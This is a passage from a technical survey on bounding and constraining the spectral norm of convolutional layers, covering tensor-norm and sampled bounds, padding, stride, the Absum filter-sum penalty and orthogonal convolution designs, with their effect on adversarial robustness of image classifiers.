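| Local Fourier analysis | n² | c³ | None | Circular |
| Exact method on a tensor-train kernel | n² log n | r³ | None if the outer factors are orthogonal | Circular |
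| Depthwise separable layer | n² log n for the filters, none for the mixing | c for the filters, c² per step for the mixing | Above for the product, if the power iteration has converged | Circular and zero |
| Pan and Mishra | None | c² log c | Either | None established for several channels |

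## Upper bounds that do not depend on input size, and the effect of padding

A layer applies the same kernel to maps of every size, so its response to stripes of a given width doesn't depend on the map size n, which only determines which widths fit on the grid. A single bound on the spectral norm can therefore hold for every input size, and the computation needed to find it doesn't grow with n.

The wave (u, v) advances by an angle of 2πu/n from one row to the next and by 2πv/n from one column to the next. The frequency response matrix P(u, v) depends on the wave only through these two angles. As in local Fourier analysis, it is the sum of the k² weight matrices, each multiplied by a complex number of magnitude 1 that the angles determine. This sum is a trigonometric polynomial, which is defined at all angles, including those that no wave on an n × n grid has.

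*Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (Yi, 2020) shows that the singular values of a layer with circular padding are those of this function at n × n evenly spaced pairs of angles. The function's largest norm over all angles, the peak response, is therefore an upper bound on σ for every n. For example, the kernel (1, −1) has a peak response of 2, at an angle of 180 degrees. On a row with an even number of pixels, 180 degrees is one of the sampled angles, so the norm is exactly 2. On a row with an odd number it isn't, and the norm is 1.90 for 5 pixels and 1.997 for 31.

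Finding the peak exactly is difficult because maximising a trigonometric polynomial is NP-hard, as Araujo, Negrevergne and colleagues (2021) note in *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory*. No known exact method stays fast as the polynomials grow, so practical methods either bound the peak from the weights or sample the response at a limited number of angles.

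### The reshaped kernel

The fastest substitute for σ to compute is the spectral norm of the kernel reshaped into a matrix with c rows and k²c columns. Singla and Feizi attribute this method to Yoshida and Miyato in 2017 and to Miyato and colleagues in 2018. A step of power iteration on this matrix takes time proportional to c²k², and one per training step is enough if the program keeps the singular vectors between training steps.

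The reshaped matrix maps one k × k patch of the input to the c output values at one position. Its norm does not account for the overlap between patches. For example, a 3 × 3 filter of ones becomes a row of nine ones, with norm 3. But with circular padding, the filter multiplies a constant image by 9, so the convolution's true norm is 9, attained at frequency zero.

Counting the overlaps turns the shortcut into a valid bound. At stride 1, each input value belongs to at most k² patches, so the squared lengths of all the patches add up to at most k² times the squared length of the input. The output is therefore at most kτ times as long as the input, where τ is the norm of the reshaped matrix. The layer's norm σ is at least τ, because the reshaped matrix is part of the layer's full matrix. So σ lies between τ and kτ, and the filter of ones attains the upper bound.

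Singla and Feizi found that σ was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the reshaped norm in the 3 × 3 layers of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. Multiplying the reshaped norm by 3 gave a valid upper bound that was 10 to 82 per cent above σ.

### Four reshapings and the tensor norm

Singla and Feizi reshape the kernel in four ways and take the smallest of the four norms, again multiplied by k. Each of the four gives a bound for the same reason. If the input channels and the output channels are each weighted by a vector of length 1, the layer's response to a wave is a sum over all kernel entries, each multiplied by an input weight, an output weight, a phase for its row and a phase for its column. The k row phases all have magnitude 1, so they form a vector of length √k, and so do the column phases. Scaling both vectors to length 1 takes out a factor of k.

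This leaves the kernel applied to four unit vectors. When the kernel is reshaped into a matrix, some of these vectors multiply it from the left and the rest from the right, so the result can't exceed the matrix's norm. The row phases and the column phases can each be grouped with either the input or the output channels, which gives the four matrices.

On the same ResNet-18, each of the four bounds was the smallest for at least one layer. Singla and Feizi say their overall bound is within 1.5 times the exact norm except in the first layer, but their own table shows ratios of about 1.55 for three other layers. Computing the bound took about half a second for all 17 layers, compared with 5 seconds for power iteration through the layers. The bound gets looser as kernels grow. For random kernels with 64 channels, it was 1.70 times the exact norm at 3 × 3 and 2.55 times at 7 × 7.

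*Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba, 2024) bounds σ without reshaping the kernel. Its bound is k times the tensor norm, which is the largest value obtained by multiplying the kernel by four vectors of length 1, one for each dimension of the kernel. The norm of a reshaped matrix also allows combinations that don't split into separate vectors, so the tensor norm never exceeds the norm of any reshaped matrix, and this bound is at least as tight as the one from reshaping. It is also at most k times σ. For kernels with three spatial dimensions, as used on medical scans, the factor is k^1.5, or about 5.2 for a 3 × 3 × 3 kernel.

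The program computes the tensor norm by fixing three of the vectors, solving for the best fourth, and cycling through all four. A cycle takes about 4c²k² multiplications, while a power step through the layer takes 2n²c²k², which is n²/2 times as many. That factor is 512 on a 32 × 32 map but only 8 on a 4 × 4 map. The cycle must use complex numbers because the phases are complex. Grishina and colleagues construct an example in which real vectors give a supposed bound of 4 for a layer with norm 8.

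The procedure can also stop at a local maximum, which would make the result too low, so Grishina and colleagues recommend several random starts. On random 3 × 3 kernels their result was 1 to 4 per cent above the true norm, compared with 65 to 73 per cent for the four-matrix bound. On trained layers the advantage was smaller.

Yi proves another upper bound, which is the sum of the norms of the k² weight matrices, one for each kernel position. This follows from the formula for P, since the norm of a sum of matrices can't exceed the sum of their norms. On trained 3 × 3 layers, this bound was looser than the smaller of two of Singla and Feizi's four bounds, but took less than a tenth of the time to compute.

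No one bound is tightest for every kernel. For the 3 × 3 edge-detection kernel described earlier, Yi's sum equals the true norm of 8, but the tensor norm gives a bound of 13.3. The tensor norm is looser here because it allows vectors that concentrate on the large central weight, whereas a wave has the same magnitude at every position.

### Sampling the frequency response

Araujo and colleagues compute their bound directly from the filters' frequency responses. For each output channel, they add up the squared magnitudes of its filters' responses at each frequency and take the largest sum. They then add these maxima over the output channels and take the square root.

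This formula gives the exact peak response for a layer with one output channel, but it can greatly overestimate the norm when there are many. It combines the peak responses of all the output channels, even if they occur at different frequencies or no single input could produce them all. For example, a 1 × 1 layer that copies 64 channels unchanged has a norm of 1, but the formula gives 8.

Araujo and colleagues find the maxima by evaluating the response on a 10 × 10 grid of angles. The true peak may fall between grid points, so the sampled maximum can be too low. In a test on 20 kernels from a trained model, the computed values averaged 0.992 of the true norm for kernels with one channel and 0.984 for kernels with 32. These averages are below 1, so the computed values are not always upper bounds. The sizes they list suggest that all these kernels had a single input or output channel. If so,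 the test did not cover the case where the formula is loosest.

In the same test, the exact Fourier method's result averages only 0.43 of the true norm for the one-channel kernels, and Araujo and colleagues call the method loose. That figure is hard to believe, because their paper cites a sampling theorem by Pfister and Bresler which implies that the circular norm of a 3 × 3 kernel on a 4 × 4 map is at least half the peak response, and this minimum is higher on larger maps.

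That theorem also supplies the missing correction. For an N × N grid and an odd kernel size k, the peak response is at most

N/(N − k + 1) × the largest sampled value.

Araujo and colleagues apply this bound to one polynomial at a time, but it also holds for the norm of P, because fixing the weightings of the input and output channels turns P into a single polynomial of the same degree. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the factor is 1.25 with 100 samples, 1.11 with 400 and 1.04 with 2,500. The exact method needs 50,176 matrices for a 224 × 224 map.

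This correction also gives a valid bound for the earlier counterexample to the version published by Delattre and colleagues. On a 3 × 3 grid the factor is 3, which raises the sampled value from 9 to 27, above the true value of 25. Their version applies the correction after Gram iteration, which doubles the polynomial's degree in each round and so requires a finer grid.

The table compares the bounds. The ratios in the first and fourth rows are relative to the circular norm, and the sets of layers differ slightly.

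| Bound | Calculation | Cost | Ratio to σ in 3 × 3 layers of a trained ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reshaped kernel | One matrix norm, times k | c²k² per step | 1.10 to 1.82 |
| Singla and Feizi | Smallest of four matrix norms, times k | c²k² per step | 1.12 to 1.56 |
| Grishina and colleagues | Tensor norm, times k | c²k² per step | 1.01 to 1.43 |
| Yi | Sum of k² matrix norms | c²k² per step | 1.26 to 2.20 |
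| Araujo and colleagues | One maximum per output channel, combined | N²c²k² | Not reported |
| Corrected N × N grid | Largest norm among N² matrices | N²c²k², plus N²c² per step | At most N/(N − 2) times the peak response |

### Results as training penalties

These bounds have mostly been used as penalties, added to the training loss for every layer. Singla and Feizi's penalty raised the accuracy of a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay from 92.53 to 93.26 per cent. Clipping the exact singular values at 0.5 gave 93.30 per cent. On large images, the penalty lengthened an epoch by only 9.7 per cent, far less than clipping did. But they tried 13 penalty strengths, three of which lowered accuracy, and accuracy differed by one percentage point between two neighbouring strengths. The best strength's gain of 0.73 points is therefore weak evidence that the penalty improves accuracy.

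Grishina and colleagues compared the tensor-norm penalty with Singla and Feizi's on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Accuracy rose from 73.84 per cent to 74.99 with the tensor norm and to 74.91 with Singla and Feizi's bound, so the tighter tensor-norm bound gave almost no extra benefit. On ImageNet, a ResNet-34 improved from 73.37 to 73.51 per cent. An epoch on CIFAR-100 took 143.6 seconds with the tensor-norm penalty, 141.0 without a penalty and 242.5 with the bound from Araujo and colleagues. The exact method and Gram iteration ran out of memory.

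Yi's sum of norms raised the accuracy of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 by 0.8 points, about 0.3 points less than Singla and Feizi's penalty did, and saved more than 30 per cent of the running time.

Araujo and colleagues tested the robustness of networks trained adversarially with a penalty on the logarithm of each layer's bound, including a bound for batch normalisation. The table gives a wide residual network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent. The attacks are PGD with a limit of 8/255 and the Carlini and Wagner attack with an ℓ2 limit of 0.8.

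| Training | Clean images | PGD | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.4 | 42.6 | 33.4 |
| With a power-iteration penalty | 78.8 | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| With the Toeplitz penalty | 80.8 | 45.7 | 43.8 |

The penalty helped much more against the ℓ2 attack, which fits the fact that the spectral norm limits how much a layer can stretch Euclidean length. It also lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.6 points. On ImageNet, however, a ResNet-101's accuracy rose by a point on clean images and from 9.9 to 12.9 per cent under ℓ2 perturbations of length 3. Kanai and colleagues, who left batch normalisation unconstrained, had found no benefit from combining their constraint with adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

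Singla and Feizi used their bound to certify a small MNIST network with one convolutional layer. With a penalty on its curvature, the network classified 75 per cent of the test images correctly with a certified radius above 0.5, and its clean accuracy was 94.9 per cent. A radius of 0.5 is far too small to cover the waves that Tsuzuku and Sato used on MNIST.

### Zero padding

Most real networks use zero padding, which cuts waves off at the edges, so they are no longer exact singular directions. Yi proves that the peak response is still an upper bound on the norm.

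The n × n input can be placed on a larger map of zeros with circular padding, leaving at least k − 1 empty rows and columns. The wrapped edges then bring in only zeros, so the layer on the larger map produces every output of the zero-padded layer, plus a few more around the border. Removing the extra outputs cannot increase the output's Euclidean norm. The spectral norm of the zero-padded layer is therefore at most that of the circular layer on the larger map, which is at most the peak response.

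With circular padding, the 3 × 3 filter of ones has a norm of 9 on every map. Zero padding lowers the norm to 6.85 on a 4 × 4 map, 8.29 on an 8 × 8 map and 8.95 on a 32 × 32 map. The drop is larger on small maps because zero padding reduces a constant image's output at the edges, which make up a larger share of a small map.

The norm computed with circular padding can also be too low for a layer that uses zero padding. On a row of three pixels, the filter (−2, 1, −2) has a norm of 3 with circular padding and 3.83 with zero padding, while its peak response is 5. The circular norm uses the response at only three frequencies, none of them near the peak. For a 3 × 3 kernel, the sampling theorem limits this error to 7 per cent on a 32 × 32 map and 33 per cent on an 8 × 8 map. To get a firm bound for a small map, a program can sample the response on a finer grid than the map's own.

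Published figures for the same trained ResNet-18 suggest how much the norms for circular and zero padding usually differ. Singla and Feizi list norms for circular padding, and Grishina and colleagues list exact norms, apparently for zero padding. Their values for the four-matrix bound agree, so the weights must be the same. The circular norms are less than 1 per cent higher in the stride-1 layers of the first two stages, about 2 per cent higher in the third stage, and 8 to 10 per cent higher in the last stage, where the maps are only 7 × 7 for standard ImageNet images.

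Yi also proves that the average difference between the circular and zero-padded singular values shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but an average over all cn² values gives little information about the largest one. Yi's approximation, which smooths and resamples the circular values, came closer to the exact ones on 10 × 10 maps with little extra computation.

Delattre and colleagues give two bounds for zero padding, both based on Gram iteration. One multiplies the circular estimate by a correction. Its proof uses the same version of the sampling theorem as their coarse-grid result, with the same missing factor of 2, so it doesn't establish the correction as printed. For a 3 × 3 kernel and six rounds of Gram iteration, the theorem also requires a map at least 65 positions wide.

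The other bound does not use frequencies. In each round, the program convolves the kernel with itself, and after the last round it adds up the absolute weights and takes a root. Delattre and colleagues found this the most accurate of the methods they compared in tests on zero-padded layers with up to 32 channels. The calculation does not use the input size n, so it can converge only to the peak response, although they write that it converges to the layer's true norm. For the filter of ones it gives 9 after every round, which is 31 per cent too high on a 4 × 4 map. The kernel also nearly doubles in width each round, so a 3 × 3 kernel grows to 129 × 129 after six rounds.

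### Stride

A layer with stride s keeps one of every s² positions in the stride-1 output. Discarding outputs can't increase the norm, so any upper bound for stride 1 still holds, but it is often much too high. On the ResNet-18's first layer, which has 7 × 7 filters and a stride of 2, Singla and Feizi's bound is 28.9 and the true norm is 8.2.

To compute the norm exactly for circular padding, Senderovich and colleagues group the frequencies that the stride makes indistinguishable. With a stride of 2, each group has four matrices P(u, v). Placing them side by side and dividing by 2 gives a c × 4c matrix, one for each group, and σ is the largest norm among these combined matrices.

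For the filter of ones, stride 2 lowers the norm from 9 to 5. A constant image is no longer the worst input, because the layer stretches it by a factor of only 4.5. In one dimension, the worst input for the filter (1, 1, 1) is the pattern (1, 2, 1, 2), which mixes a constant with an alternating wave. The layer keeps only the outputs centred on the ones, each equal to 2 + 1 + 2 = 5.

By the same overlap argument, an input value belongs to at most ⌈k/s⌉² patches when the stride is s, where the brackets mean rounding up, so the factor k in the reshaped-kernel bound becomes ⌈k/s⌉. Grishina and colleagues prove the corresponding result for the tensor norm by treating the strided layer as a stride-1 layer with s²c input channels and a smaller kernel. Their bound for the filter of ones at stride 2 is 5.24.

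When the stride is at least as large as the kernel, patches don't overlap and the bound is exact. When the stride doesn't divide the kernel size, the method pads the kernel with zeros, which loosens the bound. For random 5 × 5 kernels at stride 4, the bound was 55 per cent too high.

An iterative method can return a value slightly below the true norm even when the formula it evaluates is an upper bound. In these tests, Singla and Feizi's bound for 3 × 3 kernels with 512 channels at stride 4 should be at least the true norm of 90.12, but the program returned 89.98 after 150 iterations.

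### Choosing a bound for a cap on waves

A bound that is wrong by a constant factor can still be used in a penalty, since the penalty's strength can be adjusted to compensate. Singla and Feizi point out that with a penalty on the logarithm, the factor k does not affect the gradient. An error in the norm matters more for a cap, because it shifts the cap itself.

Suppose a program caps the spectral norm of each convolution in an eight-block residual network at 0.5, as Kanai and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. If the norms are computed accurately and the network has no normalisation, its Lipschitz constant is at most about 6. If the program uses the reshaped norm, and the error is as large as in the trained ResNet-18, the true norms lie between about 0.8 and 1.4. The bound on the network then rises to between 60 and 4,300, and an attacker who tries every frequency may find waves that the layers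 amplify well beyond the intended limit.

A loose upper bound still keeps the true norm under the cap, but it shrinks the kernel more than necessary. If the bound is 1.56 times the true norm, dividing the kernel until the bound meets a cap of 0.5 leaves a true norm of 0.32. Looseness also varies between layers, so some lose much more of their response than others. Of the bounds that take little compute, the tensor norm is the best in this respect, provided that the program runs enough iterations.

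However, a single bound for each layer doesn't identify which frequencies exceed the cap, so a program can use it to scale down the whole kernel but not to clip only those frequencies. Sampling on a corrected grid suits a defence against single-frequency perturbations better, because it gives the response at each sampled frequency and an upper bound on the response between them. It also allows clipping with a number of decompositions that doesn't grow with the image size. With a 10 × 10 grid, a layer on a 32 × 32 map would need 100 decompositions instead of 1,024, and a peak between grid points could exceed the largest sampled value by at most 25 per cent. On the 4 × 4 maps of the last stage, the coarse grid would take more computation than the exact method, which needs only 16 decompositions.

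## Penalising the sum of filter weights instead

Even the fastest bounds on σ need an iterative calculation on each layer's weights. Kanai and colleagues wanted a penalty as simple as weight decay that would protect a network from single-frequency noise, so they penalised the sum of each filter's weights. This penalty, Absum, takes almost no computation, and it raised accuracy under the most damaging single-frequency noise on all five of their datasets. But Absum doesn't limit the spectral norm, so the argument that led to it can't fully explain those gains.

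### The sum of absolute weights

Kanai and colleagues begin by measuring a signal by its largest entry instead of its Euclidean length. A matrix's induced ∞-norm is the greatest factor by which it can increase the largest entry of an input, and it equals the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Every row of a single-channel convolution's matrix holds the same weights, so the norm is the sum of their absolute values, which is 3 for the kernel (1, 1, −1).

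The sum of the absolute weights is also an upper bound on σ, because the response K̂(u, v) adds up the weights after multiplying each by a number of magnitude 1. For (1, 1, −1), the sum is 3 and σ is at most 2.24. L1 regularisation penalises this sum, so it limits σ with a calculation that doesn't involve n.

The proof that the induced ∞-norm is at least σ covers only layers with one channel, and the inequality can fail with more. For example, a 1 × 1 layer that copies its first channel to all 64 output channels has a matrix with a single 1 in each row, so its induced ∞-norm is 1, but its spectral norm is 8. L1 regularisation still limits σ here because it adds up all 64 weights, though the bound is much looser.

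L1 regularisation worked badly. Accuracy under attack rose with the strength of the penalty up to a point, then dropped sharply because the network could no longer fit its training data. A strong L1 penalty pushes every weight towards zero, and the only filter whose absolute weights add up to zero is one that outputs zero for every input. Weight decay has the same problem.

### From absolute values to the plain sum

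To produce the output that the induced ∞-norm describes, an input must be 1 wherever the weight is positive and −1 wherever it is negative. Kanai and colleagues point out that most convolutions receive their input from a ReLU, which never outputs a negative number. They conclude that the induced ∞-norm overestimates the danger, and replace the worst-case input with a constant input of ones. Every output is then the plain sum of the weights. Training with Absum minimises

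training loss + λ × the sum, over all filters, of |the sum of the filter's weights|,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A filter here is the k × k slice of weights for one pair of input and output channels.

Penalising the sum constrains a filter much less than L1 regularisation does. Eight weights of a 3 × 3 filter can take any values, and the ninth can still bring the sum to zero. On CIFAR-10, the training loss with Absum kept falling at penalty strengths where L1 regularisation and weight decay stopped it from falling.

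However, the argument about signs has a gap. The worst non-negative input is 1 where the weights are positive and 0 elsewhere, or the reverse, rather than a constant. The kernel (1, −1) can produce an output of 1 from such an input, although its weights add up to zero.

More importantly, an attack's effect depends on the difference between the clean and perturbed signals, which can have either sign even if both signals are non-negative. For example, if a perturbation changes the pair (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), the difference is (0.1, −0.1), and the kernel (1, −1) turns it into a change of 0.2. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, their differences can take any values from −1 to 1. The largest possible change in an output is then the sum of the absolute weights, which Absum was meant to improve on.

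The sign argument also doesn't apply to the first layer in most of the experiments. Kanai and colleagues standardised the MNIST and CIFAR images to a mean of zero, so the layer's inputs included negative values.

### The update step

The penalty has a kink where a filter's sum is zero, so ordinary gradient descent would tend to jump back and forth across it. Absum instead takes a gradient step on the training loss alone and then corrects each filter. Let S be a filter's sum after the gradient step, and let t be the learning rate times λ.

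- If S is greater than k²t, subtract t from every weight.
- If S is less than −k²t, add t to every weight.
- Otherwise, subtract S/k² from every weight, which makes the sum exactly zero.

This is called a proximal update. It gives the filter that minimises half the squared distance from the current filter plus t times the absolute sum.

The table shows the update applied repeatedly to a 2 × 2 filter, written row by row, with t = 0.1 and no gradient steps in between. For comparison, the L1 update moves each weight 0.1 closer to zero.

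| Updates | Filter with Absum | Sum | Filter with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.4, 0.2, −0.3, 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.2, −0.1, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.4, 0 | 0 | 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 |
| 5 | 0.3, 0.1, −0.4, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The initial sum of 0.8 exceeds k²t, which is 0.4, so the first update subtracts 0.1 from each weight. The second update follows the third rule and brings the sum to zero. Absum then makes no further changes to the filter, whereas L1 regularisation keeps shrinking the weights until they are all zero.

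With plain gradient descent, a filter whose weights sum to zero stays that way as long as the gradient, averaged over those weights, is no larger than λ. Once λ is large enough to meet this condition, increasing it further makes little difference. This is probably why very strong Absum penalties didn't cause the drop in accuracy seen with the other two.

For each of the c² filters, the update sums k² weights and shifts them, so it takes O(c²k²) time regardless of map size. The exact Fourier method needs about 7,900 times as many operations for a 3 × 3 layer with 64 channels on a 32 × 32 map. Measured training times differ only tenfold because SNC clips only occasionally. On CIFAR-10, training with Absum converged as quickly as training with L1 regularisation.

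### A limit at one frequency

At frequency zero, every wave multiplier in the formula for K̂ is 1, so the sum of a filter's weights is K̂(0, 0), its response to a constant signal. Absum penalises only this response. The kernel (1, −1) has a penalty of 0 but a norm of 2. The 3 × 3 edge-detection kernel described earlier also has a penalty of 0, but it amplifies a checkerboard by a factor of 8. Multiplying either kernel by 1,000 would multiply its norm by 1,000 and leave its penalty at 0.

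The limit extends somewhat to neighbouring frequencies, because a small filter's response changes slowly with frequency. On a 32 × 32 map, a 3 × 3 filter whose weights add up to zero can amplify the wave (1, 0) by at most a fifth of the sum of its weights' absolute values. The limit does not extend to the finest waves. In the table above, the filter amplifies stripes that alternate from row to row by 0.8 both before and after Absum brings its sum to zero.

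Absum also treats every pair of channels separately, penalising the absolute value of every entry in the layer's frequency response matrix P(0, 0). Suppose an output channel applies (1, 1) to one input channel and (−1, −1) to another, to compare their average levels. The four weights sum to zero, but the two filters' sums are 2 and −2, so the penalty is 4λ. A strong penalty would therefore prevent the layer from making such comparisons. In a 1 × 1 layer, each filter has only one weight, so Absum becomes L1 regularisation and can reduce all the layer's weights to zero. The standard ResNet-18 has three such layers in its skip connections, and Kanai and colleagues don't mention exempting them.

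A zero sum reliably makes a filter ignore uniform changes in brightness. Perez and Yu (2025), in *Normalize Filters! Classical Wisdom for Deep Vision*, show that adding a constant to an image shifts a filter's response by that constant times the sum of its weights. They rescale each filter's positive weights to add up to 1 and its negative weights to add up to −1. An ImageNet ResNet-34 with these filters reached 73.2 per cent accuracy on ordinary images, compared with 73.3 for the standard network. After a large shift in brightness, the rescaled network's accuracy fell to 67.0 per cent and the standard network's to 2.1.

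Perez and Yu also found that ordinary training produces many filters whose sums are small relative to their absolute sums. A zero-sum constraint may therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, since it requires only a small change to these filters. However, they didn't test adversarial attacks, and Absum's protection follows directly from the mathematics for only one wave, a brightness shift.

### Possible reasons for the measured gains

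Absum's gains under SFA are too broad to be explained directly by a limit at frequency zero. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy at the worst frequency from about 12 to 54 per cent. Kanai and colleagues give (17, 17) as an example of a wave that the networks with weight decay and L1 regularisation were sensitive to. On a 32 × 32 grid, this is the mirror partner of (15, 15), which is almost a one-pixel checkerboard and about as far from frequency zero as a wave can be. The network with Absum must have kept at least 54 per cent accuracy there too.

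The direct explanation is more plausible on SVHN, where the 2021 single-wave test found ordinary networks sensitive mainly to low frequencies.

In *How Does Frequency Bias Affect the Robustness of Neural Image Classifiers*, Chan and colleagues (2022) found on four image datasets that biasing a classifier towards high frequencies helped against low-frequency perturbations but hurt against high-frequency ones. Biasing it towards low frequencies had the opposite effect. If Absum only weakened low-frequency responses, it should make networks depend more on fine detail. But on CIFAR-10 images with their finest detail removed, the network with Absum was 17 points more accurate than the unregularised one.

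Batch normalisation may explain part of Absum's advantage over L1 regularisation and weight decay in ResNet-18. It can cancel the effect of shrinking the weights by rescaling them, but weights that sum to zero still do so after rescaling. This can't be the whole explanation, because Absum also came first on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which used a small network whose description doesn't mention batch normalisation.

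Another possibility is that ReLU and strides turn fine waves at least partly into constant signals, as they do with (1, −1, 1, −1). A zero-sum filter in the next layer removes the constant part, so a limit at frequency zero in the deeper layers could weaken waves that the first layer lets through. Nobody appears to have tested this, but one could do so by applying Absum only to the first layer, and then only to the others.

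The results with PGD suggest that Absum doesn't reduce sensitivity in general. Without adversarial training, the best penalty strength on four of the five datasets was 10⁻⁷, the weakest that Kanai and colleagues tried. On MNIST they used 10⁻², and accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.1 fell from 73.81 per cent without regularisation to 58.97 per cent with Absum.

Absum looks better when combined with adversarial training. At a limit of 0.3, it raised accuracy by about 6 percentage points on MNIST (to 90.78 per cent) and about 5 on Fashion-MNIST (to 64.95 per cent). The gain on CIFAR-10 was less than a point. Kanai and colleagues infer that sensitivity to waves contributes to other weaknesses of convolutional networks. The results are consistent with this, but Absum may have helped for reasons unrelated to waves.

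Favouring large filter sums, where Absum favours small ones, can also improve robustness. *Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization* (Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2023) penalises the parts of each filter that respond to the finest patterns. A second term in the penalty applies when the filters' sums, taken together, are smaller than the coefficients for the next coarsest patterns. Against AutoAttack with a limit of 1/255, the accuracy of a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 rose from 10.8 to 29.1 per cent, averaged over five runs. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point.

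The second term probably contributed little to this. Lukasik and colleagues left it out in their least successful setting, and accuracy still rose by 14.2 points. Their result therefore shows that a network can become more robust without a penalty on large sums, but not that large sums make it robust. Their networks also became slightly worse at handling changes in brightness and contrast, as one would expect if the filters respond more to constant signals.

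### Later work

Kanai and colleagues published Absum at the AAAI conference in 2020. No later paper that uses, extends or criticises it has turned up, although some may exist. Perez and Yu constrain nearly the same quantity but don't discuss Absum, and neither do Lukasik and colleagues.

A more direct defence is to add waves to the training images. *Fourier-Based Augmentations for Improved Robustness and Uncertainty Calibration* (2022) does this by modifying AugMix, a method that trains a network on mixtures of altered images. This made the network much less susceptible to single-wave attacks and improved its accuracy on images with other kinds of corruption. Since the training waves cover all frequencies, the defence doesn't depend on an argument about frequency zero. Like Absum, it computes no singular values and provides no bound on σ.

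## Convolutions designed to have a bounded norm

Clipping and penalties both act on a kernel that training can enlarge. An alternative is to train unconstrained parameters and use a fixed formula to convert them into a kernel whose norm is at most 1, whatever values the parameters take. Gradient descent needs no changes. If the result is an ordinary kernel, a program can compute it once after training and store it, so the finished layer runs as fast as an unconstrained one.

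### Why most designs set every singular value to 1

The simplest such formula divides the kernel by its norm σ. This makes the largest singular value 1 but can leave the others much smaller. Over many layers, these small values shrink the differences between images, which reduces the margins and the certified radii. They also weaken the gradients during backpropagation. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) give these effects as their reason for controlling the whole spectrum, not just its largest value, in *LipSSD*, a norm-constrained object detector.

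A square matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every input. A matrix with fewer outputs than inputs cannot do this. Luo and colleagues show that its orthogonal version maps some directions to zero and preserves the length of any input perpendicular to them. Researchers call both kinds of layer orthogonal.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that, with circular padding and stride 1, a single-channel convolution preserves the L2 norm of every input only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a layer can only shift the image and flip its sign, so useful orthogonal convolutions have to mix channels. The theorem requires the input to be sufficiently larger than the kernel. On a row of three pixels, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves the norm.

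### From free parameters to a kernel

Adaptive orthogonal convolution (AOC) assembles a kernel from small pieces that are easy to make orthogonal. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures*, built AOC on BCOP, a method Li and colleagues published in 2019.

The basic piece is a kernel two pixels wide, built from a projector, which is a symmetric matrix N with N² = N. The projector splits the c channel values y at a pixel into two perpendicular parts, Ny and (I − N)y, where I is the identity matrix. The kernel's weight matrices are N and I − N, so it leaves the first part in place and shifts the second by one pixel. The two parts remain perpendicular, so the total length of the signal stays the same.

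For example, take two channels and let every entry of N be 1/2. If one pixel has the values (1, 0) and all others are zero, the output is (0.5, 0.5) at that pixel and (0.5, −0.5) at its neighbour. Each of these has squared length 0.5, so the total is 1, the same as the input's.

The same result follows from the frequency response. For a wave that a one-pixel shift multiplies by w, the response is P = N + w(I − N). Since N(I − N) = 0 and w has magnitude 1, multiplying P by its conjugate transpose gives N + (I − N) = I, so all singular values of P are 1 at every frequency.

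The program computes each projector from a matrix M of free parameters, which has fewer columns than rows. It makes the columns perpendicular and of length 1, then multiplies the result by its own transpose. To make the columns perpendicular, it first scales M down so that no singular value exceeds 1, then repeatedly replaces M with 1.5M − 0.5MMᵀM. Each round turns a singular value s into 1.5s − 0.5s³, so 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999. These steps are all multiplications and additions, so gradients can pass through them to the free parameters.

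A k × k kernel combines k − 1 horizontal pieces, k − 1 vertical ones and an orthogonal 1 × 1 kernel that mixes the channels, so a 3 × 3 kernel needs five pieces. The program first computes the single kernel that has the same effect as applying all five in sequence, and the layer then runs as an ordinary 3 × 3 convolution. The computation needed to build this kernel depends on c and k but not on the map size n.

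The calculation with w holds at every angle, including angles that no wave on the n × n grid has. The layer's peak response is therefore 1, so its norm is at most 1 on a map of any size, even with zero padding. Zero padding can still lower some singular values, and the proofs of exact orthogonality assume circular padding.

AOC cannot produce every orthogonal convolution because it has too few parameters. It also cannot build a depthwise convolution, in which each channel has its own filter, because its basic building block splits the channels and so needs at least two.

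### Adding stride

Most earlier designs imitate a stride of s by rearranging each s × s block of pixels, with c channels each, into a single pixel with s²c channels and then applying a stride-1 convolution. This multiplies the number of weights by s². Orthogonalising a matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of channels, so orthogonalisation takes s⁶ times as long, or 64 times for a stride of 2.

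AOC adds a second kind of piece, an s × s kernel with stride s. Its patches don't overlap, so the layer applies the same matrix to each patch and is orthogonal whenever that matrix is. Placing this piece after a stride-1 kernel of side k + 1 − s gives a k × k kernel. For a 3 × 3 kernel with stride 2, both pieces are 2 × 2.

The number of channels between the two pieces matters because, if one piece adds dimensions and the other removes them, the combination can shrink some inputs without mapping them to zero, which gives singular values between 0 and 1. Boissin and colleagues prove that setting this number to the larger of c_in and c_out/s² (rounded down) avoids the problem, where c_in and c_out are the numbers of input and output channels and s is the stride. A typical ResNet layer that goes from 64 to 128 channels with stride 2 therefore has 64 channels in between. Its second piece reduces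 the 256 numbers in each patch to 128, so the layer maps half of the input directions to zero.

### Training time

Boissin and colleagues timed a training step of ResNet-34 on 224 × 224 images, in milliseconds:

| Batch size | Ordinary convolution | AOC | Original BCOP code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 137 | 239 | 389 |
| 256 | 284 | 354 | 624 |
| 512 | 550 | 622 | 1,116 |

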